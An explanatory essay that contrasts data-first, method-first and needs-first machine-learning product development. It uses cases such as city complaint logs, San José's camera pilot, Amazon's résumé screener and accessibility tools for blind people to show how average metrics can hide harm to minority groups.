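# Data-first and method-first product development: how it harms minority groups, and what is proposed against it

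## What data-first and method-first development are, and how an average can hide a minority

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out rules from examples. The examples are the training data, and the resulting rules are the model. A machine-learning product uses a model to make guesses about new cases, such as whether a photograph shows a pothole or whether a borrower will repay a loan.

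A team building such a product needs a problem, data and a modelling method. In data-first development, the team starts from available data and chooses a problem they can address. In method-first development, it starts from a modelling technique it prefers, or from an existing model, and looks for a use for it. In needs-first development, it starts from what the people affected need, then decides what data and method would serve that need. It may decide that no model would.

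*Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups data-first and method-first work together as technology-centred innovation and contrasts it with design that begins with users. Separate names are more useful here because the fixes differ. A team with unsuitable data has to get other data, while a team with an unsuitable model may be able to keep its data and change the model.

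Method-first work comes partly from how firms organise themselves. In interviews for *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022), practitioners described large organisations whose AI research teams develop a capability with end users only partly in mind, then go to product teams to find a use for it. General-purpose models, such as language models, which developers train on broad data and then apply to many tasks, let small teams work this way too. As Park, Forlizzi and Zimmerman point out in *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models* (2025), a team no longer has to collect data and build a model before it tries an idea. They worked this way themselves, building prototypes that gave feedback on posters, scanned résumés and analysed tables. All the prototypes failed, and most made more work for people instead of less. The researchers then studied where other people had got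 the models to work, rather than asking what the models could do.

### The same product from three starting points

Take a product that helps a city decide which street faults to fix first.

A data-first team would probably begin with the city's complaints log. Many North American cities run a phone line or app through which residents report potholes, fallen trees and similar problems. New York's, called 311, receives more than 3 million reports a year. These reports are found data, meaning that they were recorded for another purpose and are readily available to the team. But a street may have no complaints either because it has no faults or because its residents don't report them.

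Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to tell these apart using repeat reports. The first report of a fault establishes that the fault exists. Any further reports of it, up to the moment an inspector arrives, show how readily people in that place report. If reports arrive at random but at a steady rate λ, then across many faults

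λ ≈ (number of repeat reports) ÷ (total days between first report and inspection),

and the average time a new fault waits for its first report is 1/λ. Where repeat reports come in once every ten days, a new fault goes unnoticed by the city for ten days on average; where they come in once every thirty, it waits thirty. Liu and colleagues applied this to reports about street trees in New York and about roads and water in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others, even after they controlled for the kind of incident. In New York the quick neighbourhoods tended to be denser, richer, whiter and home to more graduates. A city that ranks repairs by the raw log will treat that difference in reporting as a difference in the state of the streets.

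A pilot in San José, California, was close to method-first development. From December 2023 the city drove cameras around one council district and had four vendors run image-recognition software on the footage. In KTVU's *City of San Jose testing use of AI to identify potholes*, the city's chief information officer called it a competition: "Let them demonstrate what they can do." One vendor, whose model mainly spotted road hazards, was also training it to recognise growing homeless encampments. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the software found 97% of potholes, a service most of the vendors already sold. Accuracy was 70% for recreational vehicles and 12.5% for vehicles with people living in them. The city dropped encampment and graffiti detection from the pilot because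 of limited capacity and privacy concerns.

This case is mixed because the city did have a problem in mind. Residents were making thousands of 311 calls a year about vehicles that looked abandoned, as Government Technology's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps* reported in 2024. Still, the list of things to detect looks a lot like a list of what a car-mounted camera might pick up. The approach is also more than a passing experiment, as *AI-powered cameras mounted on cars and street sweepers are spotting road hazards* (McMurray, 2025) was still reporting on San José's cameras in November 2025.

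A needs-first team might begin instead with a wheelchair user who cannot tell from a map whether the next crossing has a kerb ramp. Existing data rarely help, so the team has to collect its own. Hosseini, Saugstad and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Global-Scale Crowd+AI Techniques to Map and Assess Sidewalks*, cite a sample of 178 US cities, of which 36 published any data on their pavements and 18 gave the locations of kerb ramps. Project Sidewalk, an online tool from the same researchers, lets anyone with a laptop move through street-level photographs and mark missing ramps, obstacles and broken surfaces. In a 2018 pilot, 1,400 users covered 2,934 km of streets in Washington, DC, and with simple quality checks such users could find 92% of the accessibility problems.

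Even then, people who use different mobility aids need different routes. The routing prototype in *Accessibility for Whom?* (2025) uses these labels to send a person with a walking cane along a path with some missing ramps but an almost clear surface. It sends a person in a motorised wheelchair along a longer path that avoids every missing ramp.

Needs-first work can also use existing data and fashionable methods. Hosseini and colleagues trained an image model on open datasets from three cities that happened to have them. But they note that the existing street-scene datasets behind many off-the-shelf models give little weight to the parts of a street that pedestrians use. A team that had started from one of those models would have found it easier to build something for drivers.

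### Where the contrast comes from

Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, gave an early statement of the contrast in a 2014 talk at a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency, held alongside NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Wallach had moved into computational social science, the study of society with digital records and statistical methods. Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* lists the talk's four themes as data, questions, models and findings.

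The Living Library's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences* reproduces a passage in which Wallach recommends "prioritizing vital social questions over data availability", which she says is more common in the social sciences. Questions about minorities often have little data behind them, a point Wallach took from Moritz Hardt's *How big data is unfair* (2014). Anyone who starts with such questions will therefore have to go beyond "convenience data sets" and general-purpose "hammer" methods, by designing the data collection and using models precise enough to show patterns that a broad method would miss. Wallach also wanted technology companies to hire social scientists in earnest, rather than one for every hundred computer scientists.

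All this concerned the analysis of data about society. It doesn't automatically extend to products, because a company also has to be able to build the product and pay for it. Wallach later partly made that extension in a podcast interview about building systems, TWIML's *Fairness in Machine Learning with Hanna Wallach*, from around the start of 2019. In it, Wallach warns against the temptation to think "there is already some dataset that I can probably repurpose". One of the examples is Street Bump, a Boston app from about 2011 that detected potholes from the movement of iPhones in cars. iPhone owners then were mostly affluent and lived in certain neighbourhoods, so the app was a poor guide to the city's potholes. Wallach also holds that unfairness can enter as early as the definition of the task, and that sometimes the right decision is not to build.

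*Data-First Visualization Design Studies* (2020) also uses the term "data-first", for projects that begin with an interesting dataset before anyone has chosen the people they are for. In a preliminary review, roughly a quarter of the published studies might have followed that order, and the researchers suspected that some teams had adjusted their accounts to match the approved order. If they are right, it can be hard to tell from a team's publications what order it worked in. In *A toolkit of dilemmas*, Domínguez Hernández and Galanos (2023) apply the term to AI. Their example is old databases that record sex as one of two values, which developers might reuse to automate decisions about transgender and non-binary people. Starting from what those people need would probably mean building and funding new datasets. The US standards institute, NIST, describes the same habit in its guidance on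 AI bias, saying that developers "go where the data is" and adapt their questions to fit.

### How an average hides a group

A model's target variable is the quantity it learns to predict. Often nobody has measured the thing the team cares about, so the team uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in. The city in the example cares about damaged streets but uses logged complaints as a proxy. In the TWIML interview, Wallach gives the examples of arrests as a proxy for crime and pupils' test scores as a proxy for good teaching. Choosing the target variable is part of problem formulation, which turns a broad goal into something a model can predict.

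A group gap is the difference in error rate or outcome between one group and another. "Minority group" can mean people who are few in the data or among the users, or people who are socially disadvantaged, and the two often overlap. Wheelchair users are usually both. Residents of New York's slow-reporting neighbourhoods may be numerous, and are a minority mainly in the social sense.

Suppose that 90% of a product's users belong to the majority and that the model is always right for them. For the other 10% it is right half the time, which on a yes-or-no question is no better than tossing a coin. Its overall accuracy is

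0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

Suppose a model serves 1,000 users, 900 from the majority and 100 from the minority, and fails 50 of them, all from the minority. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy is 50 percentage points lower for the minority than for the majority. A model that is 95% accurate for both groups has the same overall accuracy with no gap between them, because it fails 45 majority users and 5 minority users.

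The smaller a group is, the less its errors lower the average. If a minority makes up 1% of users, a model that is always right for everyone else and right half the time for the minority has an overall accuracy of 99.5%. The average also affects what a team chooses to work on. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time for the majority and 50% of the time for the minority. Making it perfect for the minority would raise overall accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, while a one-point improvement for the majority would raise it by 0.99. A team that goes by the average will choose the improvement for the majority, even if nobody on the team wishes the minority ill.

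Reporting the figures separately for each group can help reveal what an average hides, but the team must know who belongs to which group. Wallach and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 teams and found that many had no access to attributes such as race or gender, especially for individuals. The group must also appear in the test data. When a team tests a model on the same complaints log it was trained on, missing a pothole that nobody reported cannot count as a mistake.

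### Three kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is a product that works worse for some people than for others. Wallach gives the example of speech recognition systems, which a few years before the interview often failed to understand a British speaker with a lisp. Another example would be slower repairs in neighbourhoods that complain less. Measuring error rates separately for each group can reveal this kind of harm if the test data are good.

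A different harm arises when a system contributes to a decision that wrongly burdens someone. Wallach mentions a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned for fear that it would reinforce the shortage of women in its workforce. In systems that look for fraud or crime, one useful measure is the wrongful-flag rate, the share of innocent people whom the system marks as suspect. An accurate system may still do harm. In San José, city officials told Government Technology that finding lived-in vehicles would help them send outreach workers, while advocates for homeless people feared more sweeps and impounded homes. If the advocates were right, a camera that recognised every such vehicle would do more damage than one that missed most of them.

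Some needs have no product built for them at all. Lerman's 2013 essay *Big Data and Its Exclusions* compares two invented people: a well-off woman in Manhattan whose phone, bank cards, loyalty cards and toll transponder produce data all day, and a man in Camden, New Jersey, who works part-time for cash, pays cash on the bus, and has no phone or computer. Big data enthusiasts accepted messy records because they assumed that errors are random and cancel out in a large enough collection. Lerman replies that people like the man in Camden are missing systematically, because of poverty, geography or way of life, and that collecting more of the same data will not include them. Shops may then not open in their neighbourhoods, and governments that plan from such data may overlook them when providing public services.

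Lerman proposed a legal principle, "data antisubordination", under which people with a light data footprint would have some guarantee of equal treatment in public services and, to some degree, from private companies. He noted that a cruder rule, requiring companies to collect data from every group in proportion, would be a further intrusion because companies would first have to find out each person's race or class. The essay makes an argument and presents no measurements, but the scarcity of kerb-ramp data is a real example of the problem it describes. This scarcity is harder to detect than a bad error rate because a map that leaves out kerb ramps has no kerb-ramp data to check for errors.

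Researchers and practitioners disagree about what causes these harms, and hold five main views. Some think that starting from available data or a favourite method is sound, as long as the team measures the results for each group and acts on what it finds. Others blame the data, because they include too few people from minority groups or describe them badly. A third view is that the modelling method is at fault, because a technique that aims for the best average can perform badly for a small group even when the data about that group are good. A fourth is that the model may be built to predict the wrong thing, in which case it can do harm even if it predicts equally well for everyone. The fifth is that the people affected had no part in deciding what to build, or whether to build it.

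## The case for starting from available data and general methods

Much of the case for starting from available data comes from language software. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) argued that computers had done well at speech recognition and translation because people already transcribe and translate every day for others who need the results. These tasks are harder than many where progress had been slower, such as sorting documents by subject. But news agencies and the European Union need translations and broadcasters need captions, so there are huge numbers of examples that pair an input with the right output. Few people have an everyday reason to label the grammar of sentences, so a team that wants such labels has to pay skilled annotators, who are slow and often disagree.

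Halevy and colleagues therefore advised developers to use the large collections that already exist, even messy ones, instead of "hoping for annotated data that isn't available". The Brown Corpus, an older collection of English, holds a million words with carefully corrected grammatical labels. In 2006 Google released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text, which was full of misspellings and broken sentences and had no such labels. Halevy and colleagues thought the difference in size more than made up for these flaws. They also describe software that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm worked badly with thousands of photos to draw on and well with millions.

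"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" warns developers against throwing away rare events, because much web data consists of events that are individually rare but common taken together. The paper isn't about minority groups, but this argument is relevant to them. A group that supplies 1% of the data supplies 10 examples in a collection of 1,000 and 10,000 in a collection of a million. If a task needs a minimum number of examples, a very large general collection may contain enough even for a small group.

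Lerman's objection still applies, because this works only for people who leave records. Many translations exist because people were already meeting the need for them, but few cities publish the locations of their kerb ramps. A team that starts from available data will tend to improve services that already exist in some form.

### Letting the metric decide

In *On Building Better Mousetraps and Understanding the Human Condition*, Lin (2015), a computer scientist who had spent two years at Twitter, defends data-first work on different grounds. Lin separates "better science", which explains human behaviour, from "better engineering", which builds things that do well by a well-defined metric. For an engineer, Lin writes, "whatever improves those metrics should be exploited without prejudice". In one of Lin's examples, a hedge fund's researchers found that the French stock market is less likely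 to rise when it is cloudy in Paris. The fund can use this pattern for as long as it continues without knowing why it occurs, which a scientist would want to know.

Lin describes how consumer internet companies put this into practice, in a cycle that starts from a product people already use:

1. The company records what its users do, such as which pages they visit and which links they click.
2. Its data scientists look for patterns and propose a change to the product, often a model that predicts what each user will want.
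3. The company splits users at random into two groups. One keeps the old version and the other gets the new one, an arrangement known as an A/B test.
4. It compares the groups on a metric. A common one is the clickthrough rate, the number of clicks on a link divided by the number of times users had the chance to click it. If the new version does better by more than chance would explain, the company adopts it.
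5. The better product attracts more users, who produce more data for the next round.

Lin uses the random test to answer the complaint that data-first teams mistake coincidence for cause. A model trained on old records may pick up a coincidental pattern, but it will then predict badly when the company tries it on live users. Twitter used such tests on its feature that suggests accounts to follow. Some of the feature's inputs resembled ideas from sociology and others had no theory behind them, and the company judged them all by whether people clicked.

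Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a problem into their systems. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods with far more computing power overtook them. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks trained on huge datasets later did better still with even less built-in knowledge.

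Sutton is advising researchers, so the argument needs another step to support method-first product development. The step is that if a general method will overtake the specialised one anyway, a team may as well start with it and see what it can do. This is more convincing for chess than for a welfare office, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, and more computation brings a program closer to it. A welfare office can't work out which claimants it ought to investigate by adding computation.

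### Finding discrimination in people and in algorithms

Some defenders of algorithms argue that they could make decisions fairer. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein start from how hard it is to prove that a person has discriminated. A manager who rejects an applicant can give a plausible reason, and may even believe it. Nobody can rerun the manager's decision with only the applicant's race changed. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the choice of outcome to predict, inputs and training data, and can change one detail of an application to see whether the score moves. If the algorithm discriminates, its developers can change it, which is usually easier than changing the habits of many managers.

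Kleinberg and colleagues don't think this happens by itself. The law would have to make organisations keep the records and let investigators see them.

Good records can also expose discrimination by people. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, studied 2.2 million occasions between 2008 and 2011 when New York police stopped a pedestrian. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The difference might have a justification if some groups were more likely to be carrying weapons. The researchers therefore used the stops from 2008 and 2009 to estimate each person's risk R, the probability of carrying a weapon given everything the officer had recorded. They then fitted a simple equation to the later stops:

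probability of a frisk ≈ β(group) + β × R

A group's disparity is its β(group) minus the figure for white pedestrians. It was about 15 percentage points for both Black and Hispanic pedestrians. That is slightly more than the raw difference because the white pedestrians police stopped were, on average, more likely to be armed.

The usual method would have missed most of this. It adjusts for every recorded detail, including whether the officer noted "furtive movements", and gave a disparity of only 3 to 4 points. Officers' notes of such movements were correlated with race but did little to predict who had a weapon, so adjusting for them hid part of the disparity. Jung and colleagues recommend their method for algorithms as well as people, since an algorithm that isn't given a person's race can still treat equally risky people differently.

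They could measure the officers' decisions because the police department required a standard form after every stop. This suggests that record-keeping accounts for much of the advantage that Kleinberg and colleagues see in algorithms. The rest is that an investigator can rerun an algorithm on invented cases, and its developers can correct it. Whether a person or an algorithm makes the decisions, some outcomes are never observed. Police learn whether someone had a weapon only if they search, and a bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends, so estimating the risk for everyone else involves some guesswork. Jung and colleagues found that large disparities would remain even if their estimates were off by an average of half the overall rate at which frisks turned up weapons.

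### Small groups and general-purpose models

A company may never build a dedicated product for a group with few members or little money. A general-purpose model can still be useful to that group, because a much larger market has paid for its development. Image description for blind people is probably the best-documented example.

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures as well as text. For two weeks in late 2024, the participants photographed things around them, heard a one-sentence description of each photo and could ask further questions. The team found no false statements in 91.8% of the descriptions. It had earlier tested an app that used a Microsoft captioning model, and only 32% of that app's descriptions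 matched what a person would have said. The two figures are hard to compare because they use different standards, and a one-sentence description has little room for mistakes. But average satisfaction also rose from 2.76 to 4.13 out of 5, so the improvement was probably real.

The app did worse when people asked about details. It answered 22.2% of questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. When the question was about text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained something false, such as a wrong address or a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Newer models are better than GPT-4o, so these rates are likely to be lower now.

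Blind people's photographs are also more often blurred, rotated or badly framed than most users' photographs. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on 1,859 photos of household products that blind people had taken. The best, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of the products in clear photos, 75% in flawed ones and 69% in photos with several flaws. A developer who tested the model only on clear photos would see only the 98% figure. Even so, many blind people find the tools worth having. Of the 86 whom Garg and colleagues surveyed, 77% used AI to identify products at least once a week. More than half said they would use AI alone, without a human helper, when privacy mattered most to them.

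It is harder to say how many people benefit. Be My Eyes (2026), a company whose app began by connecting blind people to sighted volunteers over video, reports more than a million blind and low-vision users in over 150 countries. That total includes people who use the app only to call volunteers, and it is about 0.3% of the 340 million people the company estimates are blind or have low vision.

Some of the best examples come from blind people who built tools for themselves. Mark Morad, a blind Egyptian whose screen reader couldn't read charts and equations, wrote to developers of similar apps while still at school and got no reply. As Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026) report in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world*, Morad learned to program from YouTube and had a working app by 2023. It now has thousands of users in 140 countries and supports Arabic, which Morad had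 found missing from every competing tool. The basic version is free, and extra features cost $20 a month. Rizk and colleagues don't name the model behind it, but a self-taught teenager probably didn't train one from scratch.

Coding agents, which write software from a description in ordinary language, may make this more common. *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026) describes how five blind and low-vision people used one for up to two months. A user described a tool, the agent wrote it by combining existing vision models, and the user tried it with a phone camera and asked for changes. They made 37 tools, some of which met needs that no commercial product covered, such as picking out an Uber or interpreting other people's hand gestures. That total is a little less impressive than it looks because the study required at least 28 tools and all five people were comfortable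 with programming tools. Still, Seehorn and colleagues note that the standard apps suit simple, common tasks and that people often abandon them.

These cases support general-purpose models more clearly than they support method-first development. A large company built the model without starting from blind people's needs, but Morad and the five tool-makers started from those needs and used the model because it was available. The gain in access came from combining a general-purpose model with development that started from blind people's needs.

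### Averages and people who leave

Lin accepts several limits on the argument. It mainly concerns social media and other online activity where mistakes cost little money and pose little risk to health, and uses with higher stakes need much more care. A badly chosen metric can damage a company, for example by rewarding short-term gains that reduce later growth. Adding more data eventually brings smaller benefits. A team that can't explain why a pattern helps is unlikely to notice when it stops helping, so the team has to keep checking.

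Reading medicine labels already falls outside those limits. But the metric can be a problem even in low-stakes products if it is an average. Suppose a change raises the success rate by 2 points for the majority, who make up 90% of users, and lowers it by 10 points for everyone else. The overall change is

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +0.8 points,

and the company adopts it. The test was fair in the sense that chance alone decided who got which version. It was never designed to find out whether everyone gained.

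People who give up on a product no longer affect its clickthrough rate, because they add neither clicks nor chances to click. If a product works 95% of the time for that majority and 50% of the time for the minority, its overall success rate is 90.5%. When half the minority leaves, the rate rises to 92.6%, even though the product hasn't improved for anyone. A count of active users, which Lin also mentions, would show the departure. But an A/B test compares two versions among current users, so it excludes people who left last year or never signed up. Research on access can have a similar gap. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) reports a survey of 1,070 disabled people who were already using AI, and all 20 participants in the GPT-4o study were experienced users of such apps.

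A defender of Lin's cycle can reply that the company should report the metric for each group. That would help where the company knows who belongs to which group, but small groups give noisy results. In a test with 100,000 people on each version, a success rate near 50% and a minority that makes up 1% of users, a difference of about 0.4 points would be statistically significant for the majority by the usual standard. For the minority, the difference would have to be about 4.4 points, so a product change could do them ten times as much harm before the company could be confident the harm was real.

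Users' ratings also miss mistakes that users can't detect. In the GPT-4o study, low satisfaction scores typically came from people who had some idea of the right answer. One participant gave the lowest score after the app misread an aeroplane seat number, which caused confusion during boarding. Someone who hears the wrong dose read out in a confident voice may well give the app five out of five. A company that chose between versions by satisfaction would therefore have much more reason to fix the seat numbers than the doses. To find the errors users miss, it would need photos with known answers, like those Garg and colleagues annotated for their test, but this is the kind of data that Halevy and colleagues advised developers not to wait for.

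## The view that the data are at fault

Many researchers trace most of the harm to minority groups back to the data, so they think good data are worth waiting for. Barocas and Selbst write in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014) that "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with". Sony AI also says that bias starts in the data in *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), its announcement of a set of photographs for testing image software. If this view is right, a data-first team's main mistake is settling for found data, which it can correct by getting better data for the same problem.

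### Too few examples

In *How big data is unfair*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt disputes the belief that algorithms must be fair because equations don't depend on skin colour. One of his arguments is that a model usually improves with more examples, and any dataset drawn evenly from a population will have fewer examples of a minority. Unless the patterns in the majority's data also hold for the minority, the model will be less accurate for the minority. Hardt doubts that a clever technique could remove the difference, since a technique that got more out of few examples would improve the majority's predictions too.

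An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a group's error rate is 0.02 + 2/√n, where n is the number of training examples from that group. With 39,600 examples from the majority and 400 from the minority, the error rates are

majority: 0.02 + 2/√39,600 ≈ 0.03, or 3%

minority: 0.02 + 2/√400 = 0.12, or 12%.

If the users are split in the same proportions as the examples, the average error is 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 12%, or about 3.1%.

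More data can reduce only the 2/√n part of the error. Halving that part takes four times as many examples, so the minority needs 1,200 more, for a total of 1,600, to bring its error down from 12% to 7%. Adding 1,200 examples to the majority would lower its error by only about 0.015 percentage points. A team that collects more data without targeting the minority gets one minority example in every hundred, so it would have to collect 120,000 examples to get the 1,200 it needs.

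The 0.02 doesn't fall with more data, because it represents cases that can't be decided from the recorded features. It may be higher for a group that those features describe poorly. If it were 0.08 for the minority, their error would start at 18% and stay above 8% however much data the team collected.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, fitted curves of this general shape to real data. They trained models on samples of different sizes, measured each group's errors and extrapolated. One task was to predict from US census records who earned more than $50,000 a year. The models missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men, and increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut that gap by 40%. The curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Another task was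 to predict ratings from the text of book reviews. For this task, they estimated that the gap between male and female authors might disappear with enough extra reviews for the gender that had fewer.

Where a gap remains, a team may need to record different information about each person. In the census data, the model missed 41% of high-earning women in managerial jobs, compared with 16% of high-earning men in such jobs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case a more detailed breakdown of managerial jobs might help.

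A small group isn't always badly served, so a team can't tell which groups are losing out from their size alone. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients. Their predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3% of the total, compared with 71% for White patients.

### Patterns that reverse

Hardt illustrates a different problem with a social network that tries to tell real names from fake ones. Among white American men, real names tend to be common, so a unique name is a sign of a fake account. In some ethnic groups names are much more varied, and a real person may well have a unique one. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, add that in such a group a popular name may be more suspicious than a unique one. They connect the example to the "Nymwars", a controversy over attempts by Google, Facebook and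 other companies to block people with uncommon names.

More examples from the minority will help correct this if the model can also tell which rule applies to whom, but more examples from the majority won't, because they only confirm the majority's rule. A company could train a separate model for each group, but it would then have to find out who belongs to which group, and Hardt notes that people may object to that. When Chen and colleagues tried separate models, errors rose for both groups because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

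### Records of past decisions

Amazon's abandoned résumé-screening tool is the usual example of found data that reproduce past decisions. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relied on accounts from five people who knew the project. From 2014, a team worked on software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, using résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

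By 2015 Amazon had realised that its software was not scoring men and women neutrally for technical jobs. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but it couldn't be sure that the models would not use others in the same way. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon told Dastin that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

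The shortage of women's résumés, which people often blame for the failure, is probably not enough to explain it. A shortage would make predictions about women less reliable, but it wouldn't by itself make them lower. For the word "women's" to count against an applicant, either the company's earlier decisions or ratings had gone against such applicants, or the models were scoring people by their resemblance to earlier applicants. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, gives the resemblance explanation and argues that such software is almost bound to reproduce the existing workforce. Dastin doesn't report what outcome the models were trained to predict, so it is hard to choose between the two explanations. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random, so better data on women might not have fixed it.

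*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers a hypothetical résumé scorer trained on the judgements of a biased hiring manager. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the manager marked 40 of 100 equally qualified women as unsuitable. A model that can tell men from women and gives each applicant the most likely label will approve all 100, because the manager approved most of them. Had the manager marked 60 as unsuitable, the model would reject all 100. A model of this type can therefore erase a mild prejudice but turn a strong one into total exclusion. Collecting more of the manager's decisions would change neither result, and testing the model on those decisions would not reveal the problem.

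Past prejudice can even lead a model to favour the group that faced it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) studies cases where the outcome is known only for the people who were selected. Suppose an employer holds women to a higher standard, partly on unrecorded qualities such as how they come across in an interview. The women who are hired will then tend to do better than men with similar records. A model trained on the job performance of those hired will favour women, and it will favour them more the more prejudiced the employer was. This depends on the performance ratings being fair, which a prejudiced employer's may not be. A team therefore has to know how its records came about before it can tell which group they favour.

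### Deleting the sensitive field

Hardt argues that removing race or gender from the data is not enough, because these traits are usually "redundantly encoded", meaning that a model can infer them from other fields. An address may reveal race in a segregated city, for example. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of the age at which a job applicant started programming, which is correlated with gender. An employer can't simply delete that too, because years of experience are relevant to a programming job.

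In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) studied 709,000 résumés from IT firms. They trained models to guess each applicant's gender from the text, then removed the words that revealed it. This eliminated much of the gendered information, but beyond a certain point it also made a model that used the edited résumés worse at screening. Amazon's approach of neutralising a few terms was therefore unlikely to be enough, and neutralising many more would have made the screening worse.

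In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone draws the legal conclusion that blocking information will rarely protect people, and proposes that organisations alter the training data instead. Altering the data may not be enough either. In an experiment for *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018), researchers altered a dataset until it showed almost no discrimination, then trained five common types of model on it. All five discriminated, with scores 13 to 33 times that of the data. The multiples are large partly because the starting figure was so small, but the result is still evidence against the view that clean data will produce a fair model.

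### Collecting and describing data on purpose

The more ambitious remedy is to plan the data before collecting them. For *Designing Data*, Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people with long experience of machine learning at a large technology company. They found that early in a project, teams are busy working out how to collect any data at all, so they take whatever is convenient. One interviewee described the people who had problems with a product as "invisible to the system because they didn't like using it".

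Hopkins and colleagues propose that a team work as follows:

1. Before collecting anything, it writes down which characteristics of people matter for the task and how it expects them to be distributed.
2. During collection, it compares the data coming in with those expectations and looks for whoever is missing.
3. Once it has a partly trained model, it measures how familiar each example is to the model, by comparing the model's internal response to that example with its responses to the training data. Unfamiliar examples show where to collect more, or where somebody recorded the data badly.

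The last step is useful because a team can't list every characteristic in advance, and because equal numbers don't guarantee equal results when some cases are harder to learn. The researchers tried the method on software that used a phone's motion sensors to tell how people hold it while typing. Models trained on the planned data did better across combinations of characteristics, such as age and gender, than models trained on less targeted datasets of similar size. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single low-stakes task.

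A team that reuses somebody else's data needs to know what is in them. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed giving each dataset a datasheet like the one that comes with every electronic component, describing its properties and recommended uses. They were responding to failures such as face-analysis products that made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Their datasheet has seven groups of questions, on a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions include which groups of people appear and in what proportions, whether those people consented to the collection, whether they can withdraw their consent, and what the data should not be used for.

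Their sample datasheet describes Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs that researchers took from online news and released in 2007. Of the people pictured, 77.5% are men, 83.5% are white, and only about 1.6% are aged 20 or under. Nobody asked the people pictured for consent. A data-first team that read this would know, before choosing a problem, that the collection was a poor basis for a product used in schools.

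Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the datasheet questions before collecting data, so that the answers can change what they do. Hopkins and colleagues point out that in practice the documentation tends to come with the finished dataset. Company lawyers and product managers can also hinder the process. When Gebru and colleagues tried the questions at two large technology companies, product teams were inclined to skip the legal and ethical ones, so the researchers scattered these among the others. Creators who assemble a dataset from websites often can't say who is in it. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for datasheets, which shows that researchers like the idea but not that products have become fairer.

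### What a consented dataset costs

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is an attempt to do most of this properly. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, with about 45% of the images from Africa. The people photographed agreed to this use, described their own ancestry and pronouns, and can withdraw at any time without returning their pay. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) documents the dataset in the format of Gebru and colleagues. Of the 27 earlier datasets that Xiang and colleagues compared with FHIBE, only four mention consent, and the creators of seven have withdrawn them.

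FHIBE is for testing models and is far too small to train a large one. The team bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and rejected nearly two-thirds of them, often because of faulty consent or copyright forms, so each image it kept cost about $30. Checking, legal work and a data platform added roughly $450,000, not counting the time of the 25 staff who worked on it. At $30 each, the 1,200 extra examples in the invented case above would cost $36,000. Bringing the minority up to the majority's 39,600 examples would cost nearly $1.2 million.

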